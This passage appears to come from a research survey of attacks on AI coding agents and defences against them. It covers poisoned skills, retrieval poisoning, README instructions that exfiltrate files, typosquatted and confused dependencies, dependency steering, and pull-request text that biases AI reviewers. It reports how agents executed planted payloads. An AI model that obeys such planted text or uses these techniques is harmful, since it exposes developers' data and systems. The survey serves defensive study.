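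The team started with 81 handwritten skills and had Claude Opus 4.6 generate variants until they had 1,070. They tested all of them on eight combinations of harness and model. The "written" column below gives the percentage of runs in which the agent produced the harmful code, whether or not the code ran, and the "executed" column gives the percentage in which the code ran.

| Harness and model | Written | Executed | Failed with an error |
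|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 16.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5 | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 33.5 | 27.1 | 10.1 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0 | 25.5 | 64.5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 61.0 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0 | 4.2 | 6.5 |

The abstract compares the range in the "written" column, 11.6% to 33.5%, with a success rate of 0% for explicit instructions under strong defences. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) repeats this as a comparison of an "identical payload". The comparison is misleading because the 0% is a rate of execution, and Qu and colleagues tested explicit instructions only on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. In the same setup, the agent executed 25 of the 1,070 documentation payloads, so the like-for-like comparison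 is 0% against 2.3%. Over so many runs, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much smaller than the abstract suggests.

The explicit instructions were also crude, plain-text commands to execute something when the task was finished. In the Context Hub test, Opus never copied the poisoned example but did follow an instruction to add a rule to CLAUDE.md that read like an ordinary project guideline. How routine the text looks may therefore matter more than whether it is an example or an instruction. Neither study tested this directly. A direct test would present the same harmful action as an example and as an instruction, with equally bland wording.

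The 11.6% figure for Codex also underestimates its vulnerability, because 61% of its runs crashed or timed out but still counted in the total. The agent wrote the harmful code in about 30% of the runs that finished.

In tests by Qu and colleagues, Sonnet executed 25 payloads under Claude Code and 115 under OpenHands, which had no comparable protections. This difference suggests that the harness matters even when the model is well aligned. Qu and colleagues argue that it matters little in that case, because only five of the payloads that Sonnet refused under Claude Code ran under OpenHands. But most of the other 110 must have been payloads that Sonnet wrote out under Claude Code without running them. The model had already accepted that harmful code, and something in the harness probably kept it from running.

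The payloads that succeeded mostly resembled routine setup. Changes to configuration and package sources made up 18 of Sonnet's 25 executions under Claude Code. Only one payload ran with all three models under Claude Code. It was a short script that added the attacker's server to the places where Python's installer looks for packages. It changed the agent's judgement about which download source to trust, and the altered setting outlasts the session. Codex wrote three similar files without breaking any of its sandbox's rules, because a project may legitimately contain such files.

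Copied code can also outlast the document it came from. *EVOMAL* (2026) studies agents that save the tools they write as skills for later tasks. When these agents used a poisoned skill as a template, their new skills also contained the attacker's code, and their skill libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the attacker had planted. Deleting the original skill would leave those copies in place.

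Qu and colleagues found several partial defences. A scanner flagged 90.7% of the poisoned skills, and only 27 of the 1,070 got past both the scanner and a model's safety training. They don't report how many harmless skills the scanner would flag. Different models also made different mistakes, so only about 1.6% of the payloads got past all three models under Claude Code. A developer could therefore have a second model from another company check the first one's work, although the team did not test this. The makers of OpenHands added a warning that text from a repository is untrusted, and the agent then refused all three of the previously successful attacks they retested, but three cases are too few to show how well the warning works in general.

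All these rates apply only after the agent has loaded the poisoned skill. An attacker would first have to get a user to install that skill from a marketplace of more than 600,000. Harnesses also load skills as guidance, which gives them more authority than a web page, so the results may overstate the risk from documentation that an agent finds.

### Vulnerable code with a comment calling it safe

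Code that an agent looks up may come with comments about its security. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) tested whether such comments could help an attacker target retrieval-augmented code generation. In this method, a program searches a collection of code for examples similar to the user's request and puts the best matches into the model's prompt.

The attacker in this study contributes to a public code collection that somebody else later uses for retrieval. The attacker has no access to the victim's system, so they guess which tasks people will request and prepare one poisoned example for each. Each example starts as secure code. In one case, a function that sends a log file to the user first checks that the file is in the log folder. The attacker replaces this check with a step that only removes spaces around the file name, so a visitor could request files from elsewhere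 on the server. The attacker also adds a comment claiming that the code validates all file paths.

The team prepared 85 such examples in Java and C, covering ten types of flaw, and added them to 12,053 secure ones. Each of the 85 appeared in the top three search results for its matching request. The table shows how many of the 85 answers contained the intended flaw, with and without CodeGuarder, a defence that adds security advice to the prompt.

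| Model | No defence | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 | 34 |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 | 51 |

The false comments contributed very little. On Code Llama, the attack produced 79 flawed answers out of 85 with the comments and 77 without them. The model still wrote 25 flawed answers when given the secure originals of the poisoned examples, so poisoning added 54, almost all because of the code itself. The comments could have added at most eight flawed answers to the 77. They might matter more with a stronger model or with CodeGuarder's advice in the prompt, but Gadey and colleagues report neither comparison.

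CodeGuarder halved the number of flawed answers from Qwen but had less effect on the two models that specialise in code. It rarely keeps the poisoned example out of the prompt, and 84 of the 85 still reached Code Llama with the defence active. The prompt then contains general advice that conflicts with a concrete piece of code that fits the task. Rejecting vulnerable examples before they enter the collection would avoid this conflict. The work on poisoned training samples showed that scanners and newer language models can find many such flaws, but Gadey and colleagues did not test them here.

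The absolute rates are uncertain because a language model judged the answers. The main judge, GLM-5.1, found the intended flaw in 80% of Qwen's undefended answers, while a second judge found it in all of them. With the defence, the figures were 40% and 61% respectively.

The perfect retrieval rate also depends on the setup. The team wrote each request to describe the function of a poisoned example, so a close match was likely. Rewording the requests made almost no difference, with Code Llama giving 78 flawed answers instead of 79. But when the team used 50 unrelated tasks from a standard security benchmark, a poisoned example appeared in the results for only eight, and six of those led to flawed code, so the attacker has to guess the task fairly well. The three models were also small, had their reasoning modes switched off and wrote each answer in one attempt. A coding agent can test its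 code and look at other sources, although the log function would pass a test that didn't request a file from outside the folder.

### Insecure answers on forums

Forum answers can reach an agent through training or a web search. *Takedown* (2025) lists the built-in tools of several coding agents, many of which can search the web and fetch pages. An answer may be insecure because its author made a mistake or because an attacker planted it. The agent can't easily tell which, and the resulting code may be equally vulnerable, but the evidence for mistakes differs a great deal from the evidence for planted answers.

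Accidental bad advice is common and well documented. For example, someone asks about a certificate error, another user suggests turning off the check, and the error disappears. Readers who only wanted the program to run may well vote the answer up. People were copying insecure answers long before they had coding agents. *Ocassionally Secure* (2024) summarises earlier studies of the problem. One found 2,859 GitHub projects that reused vulnerable C++ code from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Another found code from the forum in 15.4% of the Android apps it examined, and 97.9% of the apps with such code contained at least one insecure piece.

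Language models reproduce widespread mistakes of this kind. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) examined a common piece of code that lets visitors read files outside the intended folder. The researchers asked popular chatbots for code that does the same job, collected 80 samples and managed to exploit 76 of them. When they asked the chatbots to secure that code, 42 of the 80 results were still vulnerable. When they instead asked for secure code from the start, 56 were vulnerable.

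These chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. The experiment also doesn't show whether the flaw came from forum answers. Vulnerable code spreads from Stack Overflow to GitHub, so the models could have learned the flaw from either site or both, without an attacker planting it.

Forum users also post corrections, and a comment below an answer may warn that its code is dangerous even when nobody has edited the answer. *SOSecure* (2025) uses such comments as a defence. After a model writes code, the system searches Stack Overflow for discussions of similar code that mention security problems, and gives them to the model so that it can revise the code. In one example, GPT-4 removed a command injection flaw after being given a comment about it. An agent that fetches only the code from an answer could miss such a warning.

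There is much less evidence about planted answers. The closest result from training data comes from *Scam2Prompt* (2025), which audits commercial models for scam site addresses that they learned from the web and now write into code. The study covers text from the whole web, so it gives no rate for forums.

*The Long Con on the Web* (2026) presents 56 simulated business environments in which a fraudulent website first gives a browsing agent real help with its task and then leads it into a harmful action. The same approach might work on a forum, where an account could build a reputation with good answers before posting a bad one. But the attacker would have less control there than on their own website, because other users can vote an answer down, comment on it or edit it.

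A planted answer can do harm even if it contains no flaw. *NameTrap* (2026) describes an attack that changes only the names of variables and functions in working code, so that an agent which later extends the code is more likely to add a vulnerability. It lists forum answers, tutorials and pull requests as ways to distribute such code. The researchers published no poisoned files, so distributing code this way remains a proposal. A scanner that checked only the answer would find nothing wrong, because the vulnerability appears only in the code the agent adds.

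None of these studies reports how often an agent finds a planted forum answer through an ordinary search and then follows it. The Context Hub runs sent the agent straight to the poisoned guide, and *CodePoisonRAG* searched a collection of about 12,000 examples. On the open web, a planted forum answer would have to survive moderation and rank above many others. To measure its effect, researchers would also need a control in which the agent sees only the forum's existing answers.

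## Setup instructions and dependency files

When a developer asks an agent to set up an unfamiliar project, the agent has to rely on the project's own files. The README gives the installation commands, and dependency files such as requirements.txt list the packages. The agent can't ignore the dependency list and look for a better one, as it could with a forum answer.

Python and JavaScript packages may contain scripts that run during installation, so if an agent installs the wrong package, a warning afterwards may come too late.

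*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Aadesh Bagmar and Pushkar Saraf, July 2026) measures how often agents make this mistake after an attacker tampers with a project's setup files. The attacker edits a README or dependency file through a pull request, or publishes their own project, without touching the developer's machine.

### Three properties of a safe installation

Bagmar and Saraf define a safe installation by three properties. The package must be authentic, meaning it comes from a trusted source such as PyPI, Python's main public package registry. It must be intended, meaning its name matches the package the developer needs. It must also be safe, in the narrow sense that the requested version has no known, unpatched vulnerability.

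One edited line can break any of these properties. In the invoice project, an attacker could misspell the name of the library for web requests, or keep the right name but request an old version with a published flaw. The attacker could also add a second package server to carry out an attack called dependency confusion. Pip, Python's installer, then looks for each package on both servers and installs the highest version it finds, so the second server can replace a well-known library by offering a copy with a very high version number.

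Many companies keep their private packages on a second server, and Bagmar and Saraf found the setting that adds one in more than 5,500 README files on GitHub. An agent therefore can't treat every extra server as an attack. None of the four harnesses in the study automatically checks package names, sources or versions before installation, so the model or a person watching it has to decide whether to install.

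### What agents caught and missed

The test used twelve types of attack, each in a working Python project. The agent received a short request to read the files, install the dependencies and check that the main module loads. The request did not mention security. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine pairs of harness and model: Claude Code with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5; GitHub's Copilot CLI with Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6; Codex with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini; and Cursor with its automatic choice of model.

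A script scored each run mainly by what the agent had installed and where it came from, not by what the agent reported. An attack counted as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing. The misspelled package names in the main name tests did not exist on PyPI, so the script counted any attempt to install one as a failure. The team also ran a few harmless projects as a control, and every agent installed the right packages and gave no false warnings.

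The table adds up the runs of all nine pairs. It has thirteen rows because the team tested one attack with two kinds of server address.

| What the project contained | Property at risk | Runs caught | Pairs that caught at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling in the README | Intended | 268 of 270 | 9 |
| Changed separator, such as "azurecore" for "azure-core" | Intended | 217 of 270 | 5 |
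| Misspelling in a dependency file | Intended | 270 of 270 | 9 |
| Misspelling with a reassuring explanation | Intended | 234 of 270 | 6 |
| README and dependency file that disagree | Intended | 90 of 90 | 9 |
| 377 misspelled names in one list | Intended | 44 of 90 | 3 |
| Error message that suggests a package | Intended | 90 of 90 | 9 |
| Dependency confusion through a private server | Authentic | 55 of 90 | 5 |
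| Untrusted server at a local address | Authentic | 17 of 90 | 1 |
| Untrusted server at a public address | Authentic | 30 of 90 | 3 |
| Untrusted server named only in requirements.txt | Authentic | 25 of 90 | 1 |
| Build file that redirects the installer | Authentic | 30 of 90 | 3 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | Safe | 0 of 270 | 0 |

Agents caught nearly all the obvious misspellings of package names. They did worse with changed separators, which look like a reasonable way to write the name. Cursor accounted for 28 of the 53 failures there. In 68 of the 91 failed runs across the four main name tests, the agent noticed the problem only after trying to install the package.

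The results for source attacks were much worse, except for Opus under Claude Code, which caught every one in every run. The other eight pairs together caught the local server in 7 of 80 runs and the server named in requirements.txt in 15 of 80.

Dependency confusion is an exception to the paper's claim that agents miss source attacks almost everywhere. The Claude models caught it in all 50 of their runs, while the Codex models and Cursor caught it in 5 of 40. Some of the successes may have been luck, because models sometimes split the installation into separate commands to avoid version conflicts, without detecting the attack.

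Bagmar and Saraf suggest that training explains why agents respond differently to suspicious package names and suspicious package sources. Security advisories often mention misspelled packages, whereas an extra server usually appears in legitimate setup instructions. They did not test this explanation. Most of the source attacks were repeated ten times on one project, so the results show how consistently an agent handles that project, but not how it would handle others.

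The team repeated some attacks in JavaScript and Rust with three pairs, and agents again missed most of the untrusted sources. In Python, Opus under Claude Code refused the local server every time, but in JavaScript it installed the package and warned the user afterwards. The server results therefore differ slightly from Python's, although the team writes that they match exactly.

### The same model in a different harness

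Bagmar and Saraf gave the same model the same files in two harnesses to separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. Opus 4.8 caught the local server in 10 of 10 runs under Claude Code but in 9 of 30 under Copilot CLI. When it caught the server, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it, and found code that searched the developer's settings for passwords and keys.

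Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse pattern with the server at a public address. It caught the attack in all 10 runs under Copilot CLI and in none under Claude Code. With the build file, Claude Code was better again, at 10 of 10 against 0 of 10. For changed separators and misspellings with an explanation, Sonnet caught 37 of 60 under Claude Code and 55 of 60 under Copilot CLI. These differences are too large to be chance, so neither harness is simply the safer one. (Bagmar gives a Microsoft address, and Microsoft owns GitHub, but the results don't consistently favour GitHub's product.)

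The paper attributes Claude Code's advantage with the local server to its pause before each command, which gives the model a chance to act on warning signs. This explanation is doubtful because nobody was present during the tests to approve or reject a command. The paper attributes Copilot's advantage with the public server to a system prompt that mentions security. This is more plausible because, under Copilot CLI, both Claude models refused the public server every time but installed from the local one in 19 of 20 runs.

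However, the team did not isolate the effect of the pause or the system prompt, and harnesses also differ in how they describe tools and present files. The comparison shows that the harness can determine the outcome, but not which part of it is responsible. Tests of a model in one harness are therefore weak evidence of how safely it will install packages in another.

### Where the agent reads an instruction

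Every agent refused to follow an instruction in an error message to install a package. The message was in the project's own source code, so the attacker who wrote it could also have edited the README. Yet agents followed instructions in project files that they rejected in program output. They seem to have judged who wrote the text by where it appeared.

The transcripts show that the agents refused because the suggested package was missing from the project's declared dependencies and because the project already contained a module that did the job. Checking the declared dependencies is a sensible test of provenance, but an attacker who can edit source code can often edit the dependency list too. The existing module was specific to this project. A perfect score on one error message therefore doesn't show that agents distrust program output in general.

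A README can also lead an agent to leak private data as if doing so were part of the setup. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, took 500 real README files and added instructions to send private files elsewhere, disguised as ordinary steps such as making a backup. A computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent out the data in up to 85% of runs. The model dates from early 2025, so newer agents may do better.

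Direct commands worked best, and the agent often skipped polite suggestions because they sounded optional. It usually refused to send files by email. An instruction on a page linked from the README worked slightly better than one in the README itself, but success fell when the agent had to follow more than two links. Kao and colleagues recommend that agents follow at most one level of links. Their results suggest this would help little, because the attack was highly effective with only one level.

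Fifteen people each reviewed three altered README files, and nobody identified the planted instruction. Their task was to improve the clarity of the text, so the result applies to casual readers, not to people reviewing for security. None of the 12 rule-based scanners or 6 language models tested caught the instructions consistently without too many false alarms.

In one case, the open-source coding agent OpenDevin found the file and issued the command to send it, but its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic and stopped the leak. Kao and colleagues describe this as a gap in capability, not in security. But blocking unexpected traffic is one of a sandbox's main purposes, and here it protected the data after the model had failed to.

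### Knowledge that a model does not apply

Every agent installed the versions with known vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability in 28 of 30 runs under Claude Code and in 15 of 30 under Copilot CLI, but always after the installation. The other seven pairs of model and coding tool never mentioned one. A late warning is more useful here than with a malicious package, because a vulnerable version usually does no harm until somebody exploits the flaw, so the developer has time to upgrade.

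Sonnet 4.6 refused more often when Bagmar and Saraf made the request more specific, telling it to check every version against known vulnerabilities and not to install a vulnerable one without a warning. Refusals rose from 2 of 10 runs to 10 of 10. The baseline differs from the 0 of 30 in the main test because this was a separate test with a single package.

The Codex models installed the vulnerable version every time, even with the most detailed advice about names and sources. The same advice raised their detection of a server hidden in requirements.txt from 0% to 93%. That improvement is probably somewhat inflated, because the three models had caught the hidden server in 9 of 30 runs of the main test without any advice. The most detailed prompt also told them which setting to look for.

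Sonnet showed a similar gap between what it did and what it could notice when asked. In another test, it installed the malicious package from the local server in all 10 runs, but found the problem all 10 times when the user then asked for a quick security review. However, the user asked whether anything looked "off", and the paper reports no reviews of clean installations, so it is hard to know how often such a question would produce a false alarm.

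Bagmar and Saraf conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but that an ordinary setup task doesn't prompt them to use it. Another of their experiments complicates this conclusion. They asked Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to install 20 vulnerable package versions each in Python, Rust and JavaScript. Neither model mentioned a vulnerability in the Python or Rust runs. The JavaScript installer prints a security report after installation. Opus passed this warning on in all 20 runs, but GPT-5.5 did so only once.

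The Python result is surprising because Opus had named most of the vulnerabilities in the setup test. Those vulnerabilities dated from 2020 to 2024, whereas the later experiment used advisories from 2026. Some of the newer flaws may have been too recent for the model to know about. In that case, telling the model to use its knowledge would not help, and the agent would have to consult a current database.

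Agents also choose vulnerable versions without copying them from a project file. Bagmar and Saraf cite Singla and colleagues' study of 117,062 dependency changes, in which agents chose a known-vulnerable version in 2.46% of cases and people in 1.64%. They present their own experiment as explaining this difference. But their agents installed versions that the project had already specified, so the experiment doesn't explain why an agent would choose a vulnerable version itself.

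Outdated memory is a more likely explanation. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave agents 60 tasks that asked for a feature without mentioning any dependency. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the expected package, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%.

Most of the outdated versions in the Opus runs came from GitHub Actions, a system of reusable steps for automated builds. It has no install command that looks up the newest version, so both agents wrote an old version from memory in all 30 of their runs. Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent declared an outdated version in Python or JavaScript, where they mostly used commands that fetch the latest release. An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, so these figures don't measure the same thing as Singla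 and colleagues' study, but they show that the choice of tool can make up for old training data.

### Steering the choice of package

An attacker can also influence the agent's choice of package before the project has a dependency list. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) study what they call dependency steering, in which a skill makes an agent prefer a package the attacker controls. The user installs the skill, which looks like ordinary coding guidance, and the agent later recommends the attacker's package during harmless tasks.

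They measure the effect as

rate(S) = average over tasks q of Pr[P ∈ Deps(M(S, q))]

where M(S, q) is the agent's output for task q with skill S loaded, Deps is the set of packages named in that output, and P is the attacker's package. The packages can appear in import statements, installation commands or dependency files. The measure counts a recommendation as a success even if nobody installs the package.

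A reviewer can easily notice a skill that openly recommends the package. Liu and colleagues therefore used an automatic search to find edits that made the agent choose the package more often without changing the skill's apparent purpose. The search penalised any edit that contained the package's name in plain text, so a reviewer who looked for the name would not find it.

These edits substantially increased the rate in open models such as Llama 3.1, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder, and the skill scanners tested had difficulty detecting the edits. These models are older and weaker than those in current coding agents. In the Context Hub test, Opus never added the fake package to a project's code, so a stronger model may also resist this kind of steering.

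The effect lasts until the user removes the skill, and any packages that the agent has already added stay in the user's projects.

### Package names that nobody had registered

An instruction can become dangerous even if its author meant no harm. Many companies publish an llms.txt file, which describes their website or documentation for AI agents. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes an account of a scan in which researchers at an Israeli startup found 8,265 such files on 6,214 corporate domains. Of these files, 120 named packages or web domains that nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists copying errors, renamed packages and AI-invented documentation among the possible causes.

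The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded packages that contacted their server when installed. The first contact from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen others followed. Records of the programs that started each installation showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

This account provides evidence from real company networks, which the setup experiment could not. But it doesn't include the number of agents that read the files without installing anything, so there is no rate to compare with the experiment. It also doesn't describe the agents' permissions, so it is hard to tell what a careful user could have prevented.

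A commenter on Schneier's post quotes the researchers as saying that Clerk, a login software company, had a command in its own instruction file for a package that did not exist in the registry. A Japanese news report on the scan, *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認* (三村, 2026), adds that a real malicious package turned up in connection with Clerk.

OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, probably describes that package. The package in the entry was named clerk-next-fix-auth-protection, and its only working code ran on installation. That code sent the user's username, the computer's name and the current folder to an outside address. The name would have seemed plausible because Clerk documents a rule called "require-auth-protection" and a tool that applies fixes in bulk.

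It is unclear who uploaded the package. OSV describes the destination as attacker-controlled but does not identify the uploader. The researchers' own test packages also sent a short report to a server. The package could have been preparation for an attack, or a test by these researchers or somebody else.

### Checks before installation

A harness can check a package before its code runs, whether or not the model is suspicious. Bagmar and Saraf built such a check for Claude Code as a hook, a program that the harness runs at a fixed point and that can block a command. Before a pip installation, their hook looks for names that resemble popular packages, packages that don't exist or are less than 30 days old, unknown servers, and changes to pip's configuration. It also looks up each specified version in the OSV database and blocks any version that has a known flaw if a fixed one is available.

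The hook caught ten of the eleven attacks it was meant to stop. It missed the error message attack because the package suggested in the message was real and had nothing visibly wrong with it. The models caught that attack every time, so the two defences complement each other. In a test of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages, the name and source checks wrongly flagged five.

These results come from attacks that the hook's designers already knew about. The hook also examines only pip installation commands and, according to the published design, lets any other command through unchecked. Some other tools can install a project's dependencies without a pip command, so it is unclear how the hook would stop the poisoned build file if the agent ran the project's own setup command. Bagmar and Saraf say that a production version should inspect every package the installer is about to install.

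Sharma and colleagues designed a hook that checks dependency files as well as commands. If the agent tries to declare an outdated or nonexistent package version, the hook blocks the change and, where it can, suggests the latest release. With the hook, Opus corrected 39 of 42 outdated declarations and DeepSeek 52 of 54. A few failures had reasonable or technical causes, such as a project that needed an older version for compatibility.

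Two of DeepSeek's failures occurred because it distrusted the hook's message. The message suggested versions released after DeepSeek's training, and the model sometimes treated it as a possible prompt injection. OpenCode had returned the message as an error from the file-writing tool, without indicating that it came from a security check. Opus never treated the message as a possible injection. Claude Code labels such messages as hook feedback and tells the model to treat them as coming from the user. Distrusting instructions in program output protects an agent from false error messages, but it can also make the agent reject a genuine correction if the harness doesn't identify the source.

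Requiring the latest release has a more serious drawback, because attackers sometimes publish malicious updates to real packages. Bagmar and Saraf mention a 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models, in which people downloaded malicious versions more than 119,000 times in under three hours. During those hours, a rule requiring the newest release would have directed agents to the malicious one. Some projects wait several days before accepting an update, which reduces this risk but leaves known flaws in place for longer.

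Lists of known malicious packages can help with bad updates, and Vercel's *Blocking malicious npm packages before and during installation* describes how the hosting company uses one for JavaScript. But a list works only after somebody has detected the package and added it. In the Clerk case, according to OSV's records, a scanner flagged the package on 24 July and the database imported the finding on 27 July.

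A package promoted by dependency steering could pass all these checks. The attacker could give it an original name, publish it on the official registry a month in advance and keep it up to date. Until somebody detects its malicious code, it would look like any other little-known package. A reviewer judging whether it belongs in the project would need to know which text led the agent to choose it, but a dependency file normally records only the package's name and version.

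## Pull request text that sways security review

A review agent receives the changed code from the author of a pull request, along with a title, a description, commit messages, code comments and the author's name. This text helps when the author is honest, because a reviewer who knows the purpose of a change can judge whether the code achieves it. In an attack, the person who writes the flaw also writes the text that explains it.

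In the invoice project, a contributor could propose deleting the certificate check and write in the description that the step is redundant because the proxy handles certificates. The description gives a reviewing agent a reason to approve the change, whereas the code alone shows only that a security check was removed.

To measure the influence of such text, researchers show a model the same code several times and change only the words around it.

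### Three cues and eight models

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested three cues, each with a reassuring and an alarming version:

- **Framing** is how the prompt presents the task. The reassuring version said that correctly identifying safe code keeps development moving, and the alarming version warned that a missed vulnerability could lead to a breach.
- **Anchoring** is the pull of an earlier verdict. The prompt said that an automated analysis had marked the code as safe or as vulnerable.
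- **The halo effect** is the influence of the author's reputation. The prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer or to a newly hired junior developer.

The team also tried a second wording of each cue. Their code samples included 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their patched versions, plus 970 vulnerable samples in Python and 1,242 in Java.

Two rates describe how a reviewer performs on such samples:

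recall = vulnerable samples flagged ÷ all vulnerable samples

false positive rate = safe samples flagged ÷ all safe samples

The test needs both vulnerable and safe code, because a reviewer that flags everything has 100% recall but is useless. The Python and Java sets contained no safe code, so the team could measure only recall on them.

The average shift in recall was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation. These are percentages of each model's recall with a neutral prompt, not percentage points. For example, if a model finds 60% of the flaws with a neutral prompt, 65% with alarming text and 45% with reassuring text, the shift is 20 percentage points, or 33% of its neutral recall.

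The next table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for the first wording of each cue in C and C++. A negative number means the model found more flaws with the reassuring text.

| Model | Framing | Earlier verdict | Author's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 36.3 | 9.2 | 12.6 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 35.0 | 40.9 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 25.5 | 27.7 | 21.6 |
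| Mistral Small 3 | 29.7 | −9.4 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | −9.3 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.6 | 28.1 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

Framing shifted recall in the expected direction on every model. The reassuring version lowered it by an average of 25 points from the neutral prompt, while the warning about a breach hardly changed it. However, the framing was part of the reviewer's instructions, which an outside contributor doesn't normally write.

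Reputation had little overall effect on the three commercial models. Claude changed its verdict on 27 vulnerable samples, 12 in the expected direction and 15 in the other. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects that cancel out, but random variation could produce the same pattern, and in repeated runs Claude's gap was indistinguishable from zero.

### A change in willingness to flag code

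Across all the models and cues in the C and C++ tests, each additional point of recall came with a rise of about 0.99 points in the false positive rate. Shahriar and colleagues compare this to turning a volume knob.

A simple model of the reviewer explains the pattern. Suppose it gives each piece of code a suspicion score s and flags the code when s exceeds a threshold t. Then

recall = Pr[s > t | vulnerable]

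false positive rate = Pr[s > t | safe]

Reassuring text raises the threshold t, so the reviewer flags less code, both vulnerable and safe. Its ability to tell the two apart stays the same, because that depends on how far the scores of vulnerable code lie above those of safe code, and changing t doesn't change the scores.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploratory study of 247 vulnerable and 250 patched files in PHP, JavaScript and C. Six models reviewed every file under five framings, for a total of 14,910 queries. One framing was neutral, and the other four suggested, either weakly or strongly, that the code did or did not have a flaw.

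The table shows the detection rate (recall) minus the false-alarm rate (false positive rate). A result of zero means the model flagged vulnerable and patched files at the same rate.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt calls the code free of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2 − 96.8 = 0.4 | 3.6 − 2.0 = 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5 − 92.8 = 2.7 | 79.4 − 66.4 = 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8 − 95.2 = 1.6 | 53.8 − 49.2 = 4.6 |
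| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4 − 68.4 = 0.0 | 8.5 − 5.2 = 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4 − 95.7 = 1.7 | 75.5 − 54.9 = 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7 − 88.0 = 7.7 | 88.8 − 71.2 = 17.6 |

GPT-4o-mini went from flagging nearly every file to flagging almost none. Its detection rate fell by more than 93 points, but it had barely distinguished the two kinds of file even before that. Opus changed much less, and its false alarms fell further than its detections.

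The difference grew for every model, but this doesn't mean that the false reassurance made them more skilled. With the neutral prompt, most models flagged so many files that both rates were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference. The false-alarm rates are also too high, because some alerts on patched files identified other, real bugs. The team checked 240 alerts on patched files and found that 75% were false positives overall, but only 42.5% were for Opus.

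A change in how readily a model flags vulnerabilities can still make it useless as a reviewer. GPT-4o-mini flagged only nine of the 247 vulnerable files after the reassurance, so a project that relied on it would have missed the other 238.

Shahriar and colleagues argue that the matching rise in false positives shows bias, since a closer look at safe code should not reveal more flaws. But false positives can also rise without bias. If a trustworthy scanner has marked code as vulnerable, a reviewer who can't settle the question from the code alone has good reason to lower its threshold for reporting a flaw, and will then flag more safe code too. In a pull request, though, the contributor may have made up the scan result.

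### Why subtle flaws moved more

Some flaws are visible in a line or two, such as a write past the end of a buffer. Others require the reviewer to follow a value through the program, such as a division that fails only when an earlier step returns zero. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, two authors sorted the 14 most common types of flaw into these groups. Reputation shifted recall by an average of 17.0 points for flaws that require reasoning and 8.6 points for easily recognised ones. An earlier verdict shifted it by 16.8 and 10.5 points, respectively.

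The threshold may explain this, because a small change in t can change the verdict on a subtle flaw, whose suspicion score is close to t, but not on an obvious flaw, whose score is far above it. The team did not measure such scores, but one exception fits the explanation. The reassuring statement about keeping development moving was strong enough to reduce detection of both kinds of flaw by similar amounts.

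### Correct flags with wrong reasons

A model can correctly flag a file as vulnerable but cite a problem that doesn't exist. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared the models' explanations with the actual patches. With the neutral prompt, the explanation was wrong for 46% of Opus 4.5's correct flags and 71% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. A developer who followed a wrong explanation could change harmless code and leave the flaw in place.

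A better test of skill is the share of all vulnerable files in which a model identified the real flaw. With the neutral prompt, Opus flagged 95.7% of vulnerable files and gave the right reason for 54.0% of those, so it identified the real flaw in about 52% of all vulnerable files. When the prompt called the code free of the flaw, Opus flagged 88.8% and gave the right reason for 61.5% of those, or about 55% of all vulnerable files. For Sonnet 4.5, this share rose from about 41% to 44%. Both models therefore flagged fewer vulnerable files without identifying fewer real flaws.

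*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes the same problem in pull request reviews. The number of correct verdicts was equal, but the number of blocked changes that the reviewer had tied to the actual vulnerability differed 2.5-fold. A benchmark that counts only approvals and rejections would not show this difference.

### False assurances and false alarms

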